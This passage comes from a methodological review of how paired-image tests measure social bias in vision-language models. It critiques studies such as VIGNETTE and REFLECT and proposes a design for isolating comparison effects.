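The difference affects what the scores mean. With only two options, the model must pick one of the two people, so selection frequencies average 50%. When "none" is also an option, a low frequency could mean that the model picked the other person or that it picked neither.

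### A suspiciously good match with real photographs

Raj and colleagues repeated the decision test with real photographs of people cooking or programming. The photographs covered men and women from five groups: Black, Caucasian, East Asian, Hispanic and Indian. The researchers then compared each group's selection frequency with a matching set of synthetic pictures. This table gives averages calculated from their synthetic results, and counts how many of the 20 results for each model were the same for both kinds of picture, apart from rounding:

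| Model | Average selection frequency, programming | Average selection frequency, cooking | Results identical in real and synthetic pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 50% | 50% | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 41% | 19 of 20 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 50% | 50% | 16 of 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14% | 21% | 14 of 20 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 37% | 47% | 7 of 20 |

Raj and colleagues conclude that the biases they found with synthetic pictures also appear with real ones, but the two sets of results match too closely to be believable. Of the 100 results compared, 76 are exactly the same. For example, Llama chose Indian women as programmers in 77.08% of their pairs and Black women in 4.17%, with both photographs and synthetic pictures. Its choices varied from pair to pair, so they must have depended partly on the pictures or on chance, and either should have produced at least small differences in a new set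 of pictures. An error in compiling the results seems more likely than so many exact matches.

The only mismatch for GPT-5.2 also looks like an error. It apparently chose East Asian men as programmers in 3.75% of pairs with photographs and 43.75% of pairs with synthetic pictures. All its other results, including the 43.75%, are multiples of 1/48. The 3.75% is not, so it is probably missing a digit.

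Three of the models average below 50%, which means they often named neither person or gave an answer that didn't count. If no answer named both people, Gemini chose someone in only about 28% of the programming pairs.

The photographs don't show how models choose between men and women. Llama's results average 50% for women and 50% for men in both activities. That would be a remarkable coincidence if men had been paired with women, so the researchers almost certainly paired women with women and men with men. Raj and colleagues see signs of gender stereotypes in Gemini's answers, and Gemini chose men as the cook in about 25% of their pairs and women in about 15% of theirs. But if the pairs never mixed genders, this difference means that Gemini named a cook more often when both people were men, not that it preferred men to women.

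When LLaVA chose the cook in the synthetic pictures, its choices formed a perfect ranking. It picked Hispanic people in all their comparisons, Indian people in 75%, Caucasians in 50%, East Asians in 25% and Black people in none. The order was the same for men and women. LLaVA seems to have chosen entirely by group, and a fixed order like this is enough to make a person's chance of selection depend on who else is in the picture.

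### A hundred pictures of cooks

To check stronger models, Raj and colleagues gave 100 of their cooking composites to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Qwen3-VL-30B. All four chose some groups much more than others. The researchers conclude that even leading models "continue to perpetuate social biases".

The sample is too small to support conclusions about particular groups. A hundred composites show 200 people, so if they covered most of the 167 identities, each appeared about once. One answer could then move a group from 0% to 100%. Gemini 3 Pro's selection frequency for Japanese people was very high and Qwen's was very low, but this might be because the models disagreed on a single composite. Large differences between groups would appear even if the models had chosen at random.

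The researchers repeated the test with 100 composites from another image generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and models again seldom chose Chinese or Russian cooks. The two tests together are better evidence than the first alone, because an odd feature of one picture is unlikely to recur in the new set. The evidence is still weak if those cooks were paired the same way both times.

### What would a one-person baseline add?

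*VIGNETTE* reports no test of each person alone, although the researchers could easily have added one using their 24,700 pictures of individuals. For example, a model could rate how much a Vietnamese gardener is struggling from 1 to 10, first alone and then beside an American. Marcuzzi and colleagues asked text-only models both isolated and comparative questions. They found larger gender gaps in the comparisons, but no significant difference when the prompt contained enough information to settle the answer.

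Some of the same researchers did include a baseline in a text-only study, *Talent or Luck?* (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025). *Talent or Luck?* asked three language models whether someone's success or failure, for example in a mathematics competition, was due to effort, ability, the difficulty of the task or luck. The score is the model's total probability for effort and ability minus its total for difficulty and luck. A high score after a failure means that the model attributes the failure to the person.

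The models explained each person's success or failure, first with that person alone and then alongside someone with the same result. In the published results for pairs of men, all three models blamed people more for failure when someone else had failed too. For success, Llama 3.3 and Aya Expanse gave people more credit in pairs, while Qwen gave them less. The models chose from the same four explanations each time, so these changes aren't due to a switch from ratings to a forced choice.

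A second person can therefore change a model's judgement, but comparison intensifies a stereotype only if it widens the gap between the model's judgements of the two people. Suppose a model's blame scores for two men of different races are 0.1 and 0.2 when each fails alone, and 0.3 and 0.4 when they fail together. The model blames both men more when they fail together, but the gap between their scores is still 0.1.

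## What do other tests with paired images find?

*VIGNETTE* shows a model two people at once. In other tests with paired images, researchers make matching pictures, such as one of a man and one of a woman in the same hospital corridor, but show the model only one at a time. This is separate evaluation, which "paired" résumé studies can also use.

### One picture at a time

*Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024) introduced PAIRS, a set of matched pictures. Fraser and Kiritchenko used the image generator Midjourney to draw 50 scenes, each in four versions showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. The scenes are ambiguous, such as a person in hospital scrubs who could be a doctor or a nurse.

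The researchers showed the pictures to four models from 2023: LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl, InstructBLIP and miniGPT-4. For 20 of the scenes, the model had to choose between a job that mostly men do and one that mostly women do. The male-dominated job scored 1, the female-dominated job −1, and a refusal or any other answer 0. An unbiased model would get the same average for men and women, though not necessarily zero, because something in the background might make "doctor" the better guess.

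All four models scored significantly higher for men. They tended to call men in scrubs doctors and women in scrubs nurses, and to call men with headsets system administrators and women with headsets receptionists. The models had to choose which of two jobs a person had, and never had to choose between two people.

The results for race depended more on the question. Three of the four models gave white people higher social status, and the difference was significant for two of them. Fraser and Kiritchenko found no racial difference when they asked questions such as whether someone was a burglar or a homeowner. But when they asked for descriptions and stories about a person in an orange prison jumpsuit, all four models used crime-related words for the Black man and none did for the white woman. This is a single scene, but it shows that one question can reveal an association that another missed,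 even when the image shows only one person.

### Two photographs and a yes-or-no question

In *VISBIAS*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) gave five AI models photographs of two people in one prompt and asked whether the first person was more educated than the second, or earned more. They collected 700 real photographs of people in seven occupations, including cooks, nurses and CEOs, and drew ten random pairs from each occupation.

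They also asked a reversed version of each question. Suppose the model first sees Ana and then Ben. The original question is whether the first person is more educated than the second. For the reversed version, the model sees Ben and then Ana, and has to say whether the second person is *less* educated than the first. The original therefore asks whether Ana is more educated than Ben, and the reversed version asks whether she is less educated. Huang and colleagues count a pair as biased if the model's two answers differ:

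| Model's behaviour | Original question | Reversed question | Counts as biased? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks Ana is more educated | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thinks Ben is more educated | No | Yes | Yes |
| Thinks they are equally educated | No | No | No |
| Says yes to everything | Yes | Yes | No |

The score therefore counts any consistent judgement between two people. In pairs of a man and a woman, a model would score 100% if it always favoured men or always favoured women. A model that ignored gender and judged people by the quality of their suits could score just as high. The pairs also don't have to contain a man and a woman, and only about half would if each occupation's photographs were equally likely to be drawn.

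Few pairs counted as biased in any case:

| Model | Income, pairs out of 70 | Education, pairs out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 8 | 1 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 0 | 15 |

Huang and colleagues describe these biases as moderate. The biases look small for most of the models, but a model that answers yes every time could also get a low score.

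The same study includes multiple-choice questions about one photograph at a time, such as which income bracket the person is in. GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini refused to answer almost all of these, yet they answered the questions about pairs. LLaVA answered both kinds. It estimated higher incomes for men than for women when it saw one person, but didn't favour anyone in the 70 income pairs. We'd expect the opposite if comparison intensified the stereotype. But LLaVA may have given the same answer every time, and the switch from income brackets to yes-or-no answers could also have changed the result.

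### Two people in one scene

Several tests show people from different groups in one picture, with a question that can't be answered from the picture. Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026), in *Melange*, took their questions from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a 2022 collection of short written scenarios. In one scenario, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting. The question is which of them was the secretary, and the correct answer is that there is no way to know.

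For the picture version, the image generator FLUX drew the people and the setting separately, and the researchers combined them into one scene. The model could choose the person on the left, the person on the right or "unknown". Across 23 open models, the share of "unknown" answers was on average 29 percentage points lower with pictures than with text. When the models picked someone, they picked the stereotypical person about three-quarters of the time. A forced choice can't explain these choices, because "unknown" was always an option.

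The three-quarters figure depends on careful scoring. BBQ also has an opposite version of each question, such as who chaired the board. A fully stereotyped model would name the woman as the secretary and the man as the chair. Counting only how often it named the woman would give 50%, the same as for a model that picked at random. Rezaei and colleagues therefore worked out the stereotypical answer to each question separately.

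The written scenarios also include two people, so comparison doesn't explain the 29-point drop. In a separate check, the models identified people's groups correctly 90% to 95% of the time, so misread pictures aren't the main cause. The answer options may have contributed, because they name the groups in the text version but are only "left" and "right" in the picture version. A model trained to be careful about choosing between a man and a woman may be less careful when neither word appears.

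*BBQ-V* (Narnaware, Vayani and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models with similar questions and 4,497 real photographs from the web. The models answered in their own words, and another model graded each answer for fairness, reliance on stereotypes and three other qualities. Overall scores, where higher is better, ranged from 43% for Llama 3.2 Vision to 81% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-4o scored 75%.

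Four of the models also answered the questions without seeing the photographs, and scored 15 to 19 points higher. This isn't strong evidence that the photographs made them more biased, because the questions refer to people in an image, which gives a model without the image an obvious reason to answer that it can't tell. Narnaware and colleagues also compared the models with the text-only language models they were built on, using the original written questions. The text-only version of Qwen2.5 scored 21 points higher than the version with vision, but for Llama and Phi-4 the difference was only 4 to 6 points.

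Both projects therefore vary whether people are described in text or shown in images, but not how many people there are. A one-person version could use the same picture with the man removed, but it would need a new question, such as whether the woman arriving late is the secretary.

Two older tests are related to this work. VisoGender, published by Hall and colleagues in 2023, uses 690 images from the web to test how well models connect pronouns with people in various occupations. ModSCAN, from 2024, pairs pictures of faces and tests which person a model picks as the match for a description based on character traits from the video game *The Sims*.

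### Stories about a man and a woman

Xu and Wang (2025), in *From Individuals to Interactions*, argue that some gender bias appears only when people interact. A model might describe men and women similarly when it writes about one person, but give them stereotypical roles when they appear together. In a preliminary study, they asked models for profiles and stories about either one character or a man and a woman. The gender gaps in warm language and in character complexity were both larger with two characters.

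This is close to the claim that comparison intensifies stereotypes, but the only figures Xu and Wang give for it are in a chart. The task also changes with the number of characters, because a writer with two characters usually makes them different. If one is warm and impulsive, the other may well be cool and careful. A model that did this could assign the personalities by gender even if its underlying associations with men and women stayed the same.

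One study's main test has 1,440 prompts, each with a picture of a man and a woman and a scenario such as a dispute between teammates. Six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote a profile of each person and a story of about 500 words. In five of the models, warm words made up a larger share of women's personality traits than of men's, by about 3 to 8 percentage points. In Gemini, the share was larger for men. All six models made the woman the main character more often than the man, which doesn't fit traditional stereotypes.

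Xu and Wang also had the four open models write about two women or two men, which shows how much any two characters differ:

| Average difference between the two characters | Man and woman | Two women | Two men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm words as a share of personality traits | 25 points | 29 points | 25 points |
| Times as the subject of a sentence | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Emotion words | 16.9 | 13.8 | 13.7 |
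| Share of positive sentences | 26 points | 16 points | 17 points |

Two women differed in warmth at least as much as a man and a woman did, so the models seem to contrast any two characters on this trait. The other three differences were larger in mixed-gender pairs. This is some evidence that putting a man beside a woman makes a model treat the characters more differently, though the table doesn't show whether the differences followed stereotypes.

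When the researchers removed the pictures and kept the text, most of the biases changed in size but kept the same direction. The test therefore mainly measures how models write.

### The same faces, alone and in pairs

The closest thing to a direct test is REFLECT, the set of tasks in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*. The researchers took 48 photographs of people in six occupations and edited each face to produce ten versions, a man and a woman from each of five racial groups. They showed the same 480 pictures, both singly and in pairs, to models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

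For a single photograph, the model had to choose the person's salary from six brackets or their education from four levels. For a pair, it had to choose which version of the person seemed to have a higher income, seemed better educated, or was the one it would feel more comfortable asking for directions. This table counts a difference as clear if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Each result is for one model and one question.

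| | One photograph | Two photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gender difference | 1 of 8 results | 11 of 12 results |
| Clear racial difference | 4 of 8 results | 10 of 12 results |

The contrast for gender is striking even without the question about directions, which has no single-photograph version. At least seven of the eight remaining paired results show a clear gender difference.

However, the researchers also changed the instructions. With one photograph, the model had to answer from the person's appearance. With two, it had to "approximate how people in society might intuitively judge others", even if those judgements reflected stereotypes. A model that picks the man as the higher earner could therefore be predicting other people's judgements, and if its prediction is accurate, it has followed the instructions.

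In *Picturing Perceptions* (2026), people looked at 64 pairs of faces and chose the person more likely to have higher earnings. The faces in each pair were similar in attractiveness, apparent age and several other respects. If a model and a group of people made the same choices about the same faces, the model's answers in REFLECT would accurately describe a human stereotype, regardless of how the model would act as an employer.

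GPT-5's answers about education fit this explanation. It tended to choose men as the better educated in pairs, but gave women slightly higher levels of education when it saw one photograph. If it had used the same latent scores in both formats and always picked the higher one, the same gender should have come out ahead in both. The single-photograph difference may be due to chance, though, since only one of the eight gender results in that format was clear.

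The answer format probably matters here too, as in Rozado's test of CVs, because a difference too small to change the salary bracket can still decide a choice between A and B. The careful editing makes this more likely, since a model that has to choose between two pictures that differ only in the face has little else to base its choice on. In Gemini's income choices, it picked the same group more than 90% of the time in 79% of the pairings between groups. This measures how consistent Gemini's preferences were, not how large a salary difference it would estimate.

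Gemini's salary answers varied about twice as much by gender when the researchers used photographs from *VISBIAS* as when they used pictures in which they had edited only the face. Clothes and backgrounds probably caused part of this difference, which is a good reason to edit only the face.

In a third task, the models acted as hiring managers, recommending a salary in dollars after seeing one photograph and a short biography. Llama, GPT-5 and Gemini showed no significant gender gap across all occupations combined, although Llama and Gemini recommended different salaries for male and female cooks. Gaps in opposite directions in different occupations may have partly cancelled out. The result also fits the idea that judges rely less on stereotypes when they know something relevant about the person, but the researchers didn't test that by removing the biographies.

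### The missing experiment

Other recent work on hiring from photographs uses only one of the two formats. *FairLens* (2026) asks hiring questions about one candidate's photograph at a time. Some are open-ended and invite the model to name features of the person's appearance that might be misleading. *FairLens* reports that the open-ended questions bring out appearance-based reasoning even in models that reliably decline to judge on multiple-choice questions.

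In *Visual Persuasion* (2026), a model acts as a recruiter and chooses between two pictures. The editing instructions are to make a candidate more appealing by changing clothing, accessories and surroundings, but not the person's identity. Such a test can show how much presentation affects a choice, which is useful to know before attributing a choice between two ordinary photographs to gender.

We found no clean test of whether comparison intensifies stereotypes in vision-language models, though one may well exist. The REFLECT salary task is already half of such a test. Researchers could complete it by adding a condition where the model sees two photographs with equally good biographies and recommends a salary for each person under the same instructions. If the salary gap between men and women were larger in that condition, neither a forced choice nor a change of instructions could explain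 the increase.

The experiment would also need same-gender pairs, like those in the story test. If a male cook's recommended salary rises by $1,000 whether he appears beside a woman or another man, the woman's gender doesn't explain the increase.

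## Can a paired test exaggerate or misread a bias?

A paired test can make a judge who sees almost no difference between two people look strongly biased. It can also suggest that a judge's opinion of someone depends on who is beside them, even when that opinion never changed. And it can miss a real bias if the order of the pictures affects the judge's choices more than the people in them do.

### Equal ratings, unequal choices

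Suppose a judge's latent scores are 5.1 for a male cook and 4.9 for a female cook. On a scale of whole numbers, both scores round to 5, so separate ratings show no gap. But if the judge has to name the better cook and always picks the one with the higher latent score, he or she will choose the man every time.

Most judges are less consistent than that. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model in which each score varies randomly from one occasion to the next, and the judge picks whoever scores higher at the time. If the variation is independent for the two cooks and has a standard deviation of σ (sigma), the man's chance of being chosen is

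Φ((5.1 − 4.9) / (σ × √2))

Here Φ (phi) converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability, using the normal distribution.

| Standard deviation of each score | Man's average rating | Woman's average rating | Man chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 92% |
| 1 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 56% |

The judge prefers the man by 0.2 points in every row, so the selection frequency depends on the size of the preference relative to the noise. A frequency of 92% doesn't necessarily mean a bigger preference than 56%. Noise also makes the ratings more informative, because a noisy score sometimes crosses a rounding boundary, and the average rating then shows a gap that doesn't appear in a consistent judge's ratings.

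Some results from REFLECT, the set of tasks in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, are hard to interpret. When Llama chose which of two people earned more, it picked the same group more than 90% of the time in 63% of the pairings between groups. When it chose which was better educated, it did so in only 1% of pairings. Llama may have stronger stereotypes about income, or it may just be more consistent when it judges income.

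### Why a partner can matter when opinions stay fixed

The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, gives each candidate a fixed strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, the judge chooses A with probability *a* / (*a* + *b*). With strengths of 1, 2 and 4 for groups A, B and C, the results are:

| | Beside A | Beside B | Beside C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chosen (strength 1) | – | 33% | 20% |
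| B chosen (strength 2) | 67% | – | 33% |
| C chosen (strength 4) | 80% | 67% | – |

*VIGNETTE* measures a partner's influence with a score called PairComp. A's score with B is 33% minus 20%, or +13 points, even though the judge's opinion of A is the same in both pairings. A does better beside B only because B is a weaker rival than C.

The same arithmetic could explain why models in *VIGNETTE* more often labeled Vietnamese people as struggling when they were paired with Westerners, but showed no such change for Western people. Suppose A is American, B is a third nationality, C is Vietnamese, and each person's strength measures how much they seem to be struggling. The model picks the Vietnamese person in 80% of pairs with the American and 67% of pairs with B, so PairComp is +13. It picks the American in 20% of pairs with the Vietnamese person and 33% of pairs with B, so PairComp is −13. Fixed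 strengths can therefore produce the asymmetry that Raj and colleagues attribute to relative social status.

A model with these strengths would still have a severe stereotype about Vietnamese people, but the PairComp score doesn't show that the stereotype grew because an American was in the image.

Researchers could test this further claim by checking whether the odds multiply. If the odds of choosing A over B and of choosing B over C are both 1 to 2, then with fixed strengths the odds of choosing A over C must be 1 to 4, which is 20%. Thurstone's model predicts almost the same figure, 19%. If the judge chose A over C only 5% of the time, fixed strengths would be a poor explanation. *VIGNETTE* pairs nearly all the identities within each category, so its data should allow this test.

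But this test can't detect every comparison effect. If seeing two people together doubled every gap between latent scores, the choices would still fit a model that gives each person a fixed strength, just with the strengths further apart. Detecting the doubling requires evaluating each person separately.

### When another candidate does change the choice

Some AI judges change their preference between two candidates when another is added. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, asked vision-language models to choose the picture that best matched a prompt. In one example, a model picked picture A from three good ones. It switched to B when the researchers added a fourth picture, which was made for a different prompt and which the model rated 1.1 out of 10 when scoring it alone.

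Fixed strengths can't explain this, because a picture that almost never wins shouldn't affect the contest between A and B. To measure how often it happens, the researchers tried up to fifty worse pictures with each set of three. As a control for noise, they tried fifty nearly identical copies of one worse picture. In all five models, the share of sets whose winner depended on the added picture was 22 to 31 percentage points higher than in the control.

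These figures come from searching for a picture that changes the result. A single worse picture changed the winner about as often as a single copy or a plain grey square did. The effect also nearly disappeared when models saw only two pictures at a time.

Even paired comparisons can produce results that can't be explained by giving each picture a fixed score. In another example, one model preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. The researchers used the probabilities the model gave to each answer, so random variation in its answers can't explain this cycle. They also averaged out the order of the pictures, so how well a picture scored must have depended on its rival, unless the order affected some pairs more than others. This supports the idea that comparison can change a judgement, but the judgements were about picture quality, not about people.

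### Who comes first

In a multi-image prompt, one picture has to come before the other. In *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) shuffled the pictures in questions whose correct answers didn't depend on the order. Close to 30% of the answers changed between the best and worst runs for most of the open models, and about 25% changed for GPT-4o.

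This is partly because these models process pictures in sequence, so a model can use the first picture when it processes the second, but not the other way round. When the researchers let the model use all the other pictures, or none of them, in processing each one, accuracy became more even across positions. A standard model therefore treats two people in separate pictures slightly differently even before it processes the question.

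The models in that study are old, but newer ones are also sensitive to order. Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, gave models 300 requests for culturally specific pictures, such as a family lunch in Chile, and had them choose among three or four candidates. Each model saw the candidates in three orders:

| | Qwen3-VL, 4 billion parameters | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First picture chosen (28% expected by chance) | 49% | 27% |
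| Requests where the choice changed with the order | 60% | 43% |

The larger model had no general preference for the first picture, but the order still affected many of its choices. Checking only how often the first option wins could therefore miss an order effect. REFLECT passes both checks, since the first person won 51.1% of the time and swapping the order changed the choice in only about 2% of comparisons.

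The order in which pictures are shown can also affect a measure of stereotyping. Human annotators had marked which pictures in Seo's study contained stereotypes. On average, 12.5% of annotators saw a stereotype in a picture chosen at random, compared with 14.8% in a picture chosen by the smaller model. When Seo used the model's majority choice across three orders, the difference fell from 2.3 to 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. The original difference was also uncertain, and most of it came from the model's preference for one image generator.

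Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they share a preference for one position. The smaller Qwen model and SmolVLM2, a weaker model, both favoured pictures near the start, and when the two agreed, their choices were worse than random. Several models seldom chose Chinese cooks in *VIGNETTE*, which has no mirror-image copies of its composites. If those cooks were usually on the same side, a shared preference for the other side could explain the agreement. Raj and colleagues shuffled the answer options, but not the positions of the people in the picture.

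### What to do with two conflicting answers

Researchers can randomize each person's position in a pair or show every pair in both orders. Random placement removes an order effect only on average, over many pairs. *EditReward* (2025) recommends random placement after finding that Gemini 2.0 Flash identified the better of two pictures 55% of the time when it was on the left and 50% when it was on the right. Showing both orders corrects each pair separately, but the result depends on how researchers combine the two answers.

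Suppose a model would choose A over B 60% of the time if order had no effect, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If coming first triples a person's odds, A's odds are 4.5 to 1 when A comes first and 0.5 to 1 when B does.

| Method | A's share |
|---|---|
| Always show A first | 82% |
| Always show A second | 33% |
| Average the two percentages | 58% |
| Average the logarithms of the two odds | 60% |
| Keep only pairs where both answers agree | 69% |

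Averaging the log odds from the two orders recovers the true preference, because coming first raises a group's log odds in one order by exactly as much as coming second lowers them in the other. Averaging the percentages understates the preference slightly here, and the error grows with the order effect. If a model always chose the first person, it would choose each group half the time and look fair.

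If each answer is partly random, dropping pairs that get conflicting answers in the two orders exaggerates the preference. Among the remaining pairs, A's odds of winning are the product of its odds in the two positions. The order effect cancels out, but the preference counts twice, so odds of 1.5 become 2.25. *Visual Persuasion* sets aside pairs with conflicting answers, and REFLECT discards them. Such pairs were so rare in REFLECT that dropping them can't have changed the overall results much.

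Chang and colleagues use the logarithm method to select pictures. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, the method achieved 64% of the improvement possible with perfect selection, as measured by a separate model that predicts human preferences. Comparing each pair in only one order achieved 48%, and rating each picture separately from 1 to 10 achieved 43%. Pairwise comparison can therefore be more accurate than separate ratings once researchers correct for order, at least for picture quality. The correction works fully only if the advantage of coming first is the same for every pair.

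### Refusals and confused positions

A paired test can exaggerate a bias if researchers drop refusals, because the remaining pairs may be only those where the model had a preference. Suppose a model is shown 100 pairs, each with a man and a woman. It refuses to choose in 80 because it finds no relevant difference, picks the man in 15 and picks the woman in 5. It picks the man in 75% of the pairs it answers, which looks like a strong bias, but in only 15% of all pairs. Researchers need to report refusals as a separate result.

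Models refused to answer about 17% of the comparisons in REFLECT, most often when asked which person they would feel more comfortable asking for directions. The researchers checked whether refusals removed some groups more than others, and found no difference by gender and a small one by race. That check wouldn't detect the problem in the example, where refusals affect men and women equally.

The main tests in *VIGNETTE* have the opposite problem because Raj and colleagues used software that restricts a model to the listed answers. A model that would have refused had to choose anyway, and its choice counts as much as one based on a clear preference.

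Even when a model answers, it may mix up which person is on which side. Suppose a model prefers the man in 80% of composites but confuses left and right 20% of the time. It will name the man's position in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. If it confused the sides half the time, the result would be 50% and the data would show no bias. If it usually gave the opposite side, it would seem to prefer the woman.

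Such mix-ups may explain some of the shifts in *VIGNETTE* when the answer options were positions instead of group names. Researchers could check for them by showing the model a composite of one person cooking and another programming, and asking which side the cook is on. They could then exclude models that fail, or correct for the error rate. In the example, the correction gives (0.68 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.8, the original 80%.

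### The kitchen behind the cook

Two photographs of cooks usually differ in more than the person shown. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025), Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues studied four widely used collections of real photographs. They first trained software to guess a person's gender from one kind of information at a time. It was right 71% to 81% of the time based only on which objects were in the photograph, and 58% to 66% of the time based only on the background.

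The researchers then changed these features and measured gender bias again. Their bias score is the difference between how often a model answers "yes" for men and for women to questions such as "Is this person selfish?" Hiding 10% of the objects changed LLaVA-OneVision's score by about 20% on average. Slightly blurring the background changed its score by 166% on one collection and by 8% on another. Such changes also altered the ranking of models. On one collection, Qwen2-VL went from least biased to second most biased when they hid objects.

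The largest percentages may overstate the changes because they are relative to scores that can be very small. A change from 0.02 to 0.05 is an increase of 150%. Hiding an object, such as a tool that indicates someone's job, can also remove information that a model could reasonably use. Still, the results show that a bias score from ordinary photographs can reflect the surroundings as well as the person's gender. Hirota and colleagues recommend reporting how much a score changes when the surroundings do.

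Their tests used one photograph at a time, but the problem could be worse in pairs. Suppose a model gives two cooks the same underlying score but adds 0.2 for a tidier kitchen. If it rates them separately, both scores might round to 5, but if it has to choose between them, a consistent model would pick the cook in the tidier kitchen every time.

This could easily happen with the pictures in *VIGNETTE*. Two annotators looked at 1,200 pictures of individuals and marked the clues they had used to recognise each identity. Each annotator marked objects in about 900 pictures, clothing in about 850, the background in at least 500, and facial features in fewer than 450. Raj and colleagues let these features vary because they consider some of them part of an identity, such as a Sikh man's turban. That reasoning makes sense for a turban, but it doesn't cover a background such as a kitchen, which isn't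 part of anyone's gender.

REFLECT avoids most of the problem by editing only the face. The average change was about six times as large inside the face as outside it. The editing still altered the expression in about 12% of pictures, which could affect whom a model would ask for directions, but excluding those pictures made little difference to the results.

Researchers without such carefully edited images could show each person in each kitchen. If the model picks whoever is in the tidy kitchen, it is choosing based on the kitchen.

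### How one applicant affects another

In studies of hiring discrimination, researchers often send fictional applications to real employers and compare how many replies each group gets. Many send several applications to each vacancy, half with one kind of name and half with another. *Do Comparisons of Fictional Applicants Measure Discrimination When Search Externalities are Present?* (Phillips, 2019) shows that using several applications per vacancy can distort the result, because the applications affect each other.

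Suppose researchers send two applications with white-sounding names and two with Black-sounding names. Each Black applicant competes with two white applicants and one Black applicant, while each white applicant competes with one white and two Black applicants. The two groups therefore differ in whom they compete against as well as in their names.

Better competitors could reduce an applicant's chances by taking interview places. They could also help, if an employer sees one strong application as a sign that the whole batch is worth pursuing. A 2017 draft of Phillips's paper analyses seven earlier experiments and finds that they help more often than they hurt. On average, improving one applicant's qualities raised the other applicants' response rates by 31% as much as it raised that applicant's own.

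One of the seven, an experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan in Boston and Chicago, gave each applicant a random address. If all the other applicants to a job had addresses in neighbourhoods with twice the income, their callback rate rose by about 4.8 percentage points. The remaining applicant's rate rose by 4.6 points, although that person's application had not changed.

This kind of spillover makes discrimination look smaller in a paired test. If β is the direct effect of a name on its owner, and δ is the share of that effect that spills over onto another applicant, the measured difference is β − δβ. Suppose a Black-sounding name lowers an applicant's chance of a reply by 13 points and a competitor's chance by 3. In a paired test, the white applicant has one more Black competitor than the Black applicant does, which lowers the white applicant's chance by 3 points. The measured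 gap is therefore 10 points instead of 13.

The numbers in this example match the published paper's average correction, which raises measured discrimination by 30%. The draft's estimate was 19%. Both estimates depend on assumptions about how spillovers from race compare with those from other characteristics, so the evidence that spillovers exist is stronger than the evidence for the exact size of the correction.

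Researchers can avoid the problem by sending one application per vacancy, or by choosing each applicant's name independently. The second method sometimes produces two Black or two white applicants, so researchers can separate the effect of an applicant's own name from the effect of a competitor's. Same-gender pairs serve the same purpose in a paired test of an AI model.

### A test that isolates comparison

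To measure a comparison effect, researchers could extend the salary task in REFLECT from one person to two. The model would recommend a salary in dollars for each cook, shown alone or in a pair, and could answer "cannot tell" in either condition. The instructions, the kitchen and the quality of the biographies would stay the same.

The pairs would include a man with a woman, two men and two women, each in both orders. Every question would go into a new conversation. Invented results might look like this:

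| | Man's average salary | Woman's average salary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | $40,000 | $39,800 | $200 |
| Beside someone of the same gender | $41,000 | $40,800 | $200 |
| Beside someone of the other gender | $41,400 | $40,400 | $1,000 |

The gap widens only when a man and a woman appear together, so the comparison effect is $1,000 − $200 = $800. The $1,000 rise beside someone of the same gender isn't part of this effect, because men and women both receive it.

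The researchers would also ask which of the two people to hire, again with a "cannot tell" option. Before looking at the choices, they would predict them from the separate salaries. If each salary varies with a standard deviation of $1,000 when the model answers repeatedly, Thurstone's model predicts that a $200 gap will lead it to choose the man 56% of the time. A $1,000 gap predicts 76%. These percentages cover only the pairs where the model picks someone. There are three main possibilities:

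| Salary gap in mixed pairs | Man chosen | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 56% | The choice exposes a small preference that was already there |
| $1,000 | 76% | Seeing the two people together widened the gap |
| $200 | 76% | Something about the hiring question adds to the bias |

The prediction depends on an accurate estimate of noise. A model that always recommends the same salary for the same photograph has no measurable noise, so Thurstone's formula would predict that it chooses the man 100% of the time. Measuring how much the model's answers vary after changes that shouldn't matter can give a better estimate. In REFLECT, mirroring a photograph changed the salary bracket in about 18% of the pictures tested.

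Researchers could also make the prediction from same-gender pairs. They could find pairs of men, and pairs of women, whose separate salaries differ by $200, and record how often the model hires the person with the higher salary. If that happens 58% of the time, but the model hires the man in 72% of mixed pairs with the same gap in his favour, the salary gap alone doesn't explain the extra 14 points. This method doesn't require assuming that the noise is normally distributed.

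If the only variation is the $1,000 of noise in each salary, the test would need about 50 photographs, each edited into a man and a woman, to have an 80% chance of detecting the $800 effect. Detecting a $200 effect would take nearly 800. Adding photographs would help more than repeating questions about the same ones, because repetition can't remove the effect of a quirk in a particular picture.

Even a clear comparison effect wouldn't show whether pairing the images changed the model's latent scores or only revealed an existing difference. For open models, researchers could look at the probabilities of different salaries as well as the final answer. If higher salaries were more likely for the man than for the woman when each appeared alone, at least part of the gap was there before the comparison.

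### When the system itself ranks people

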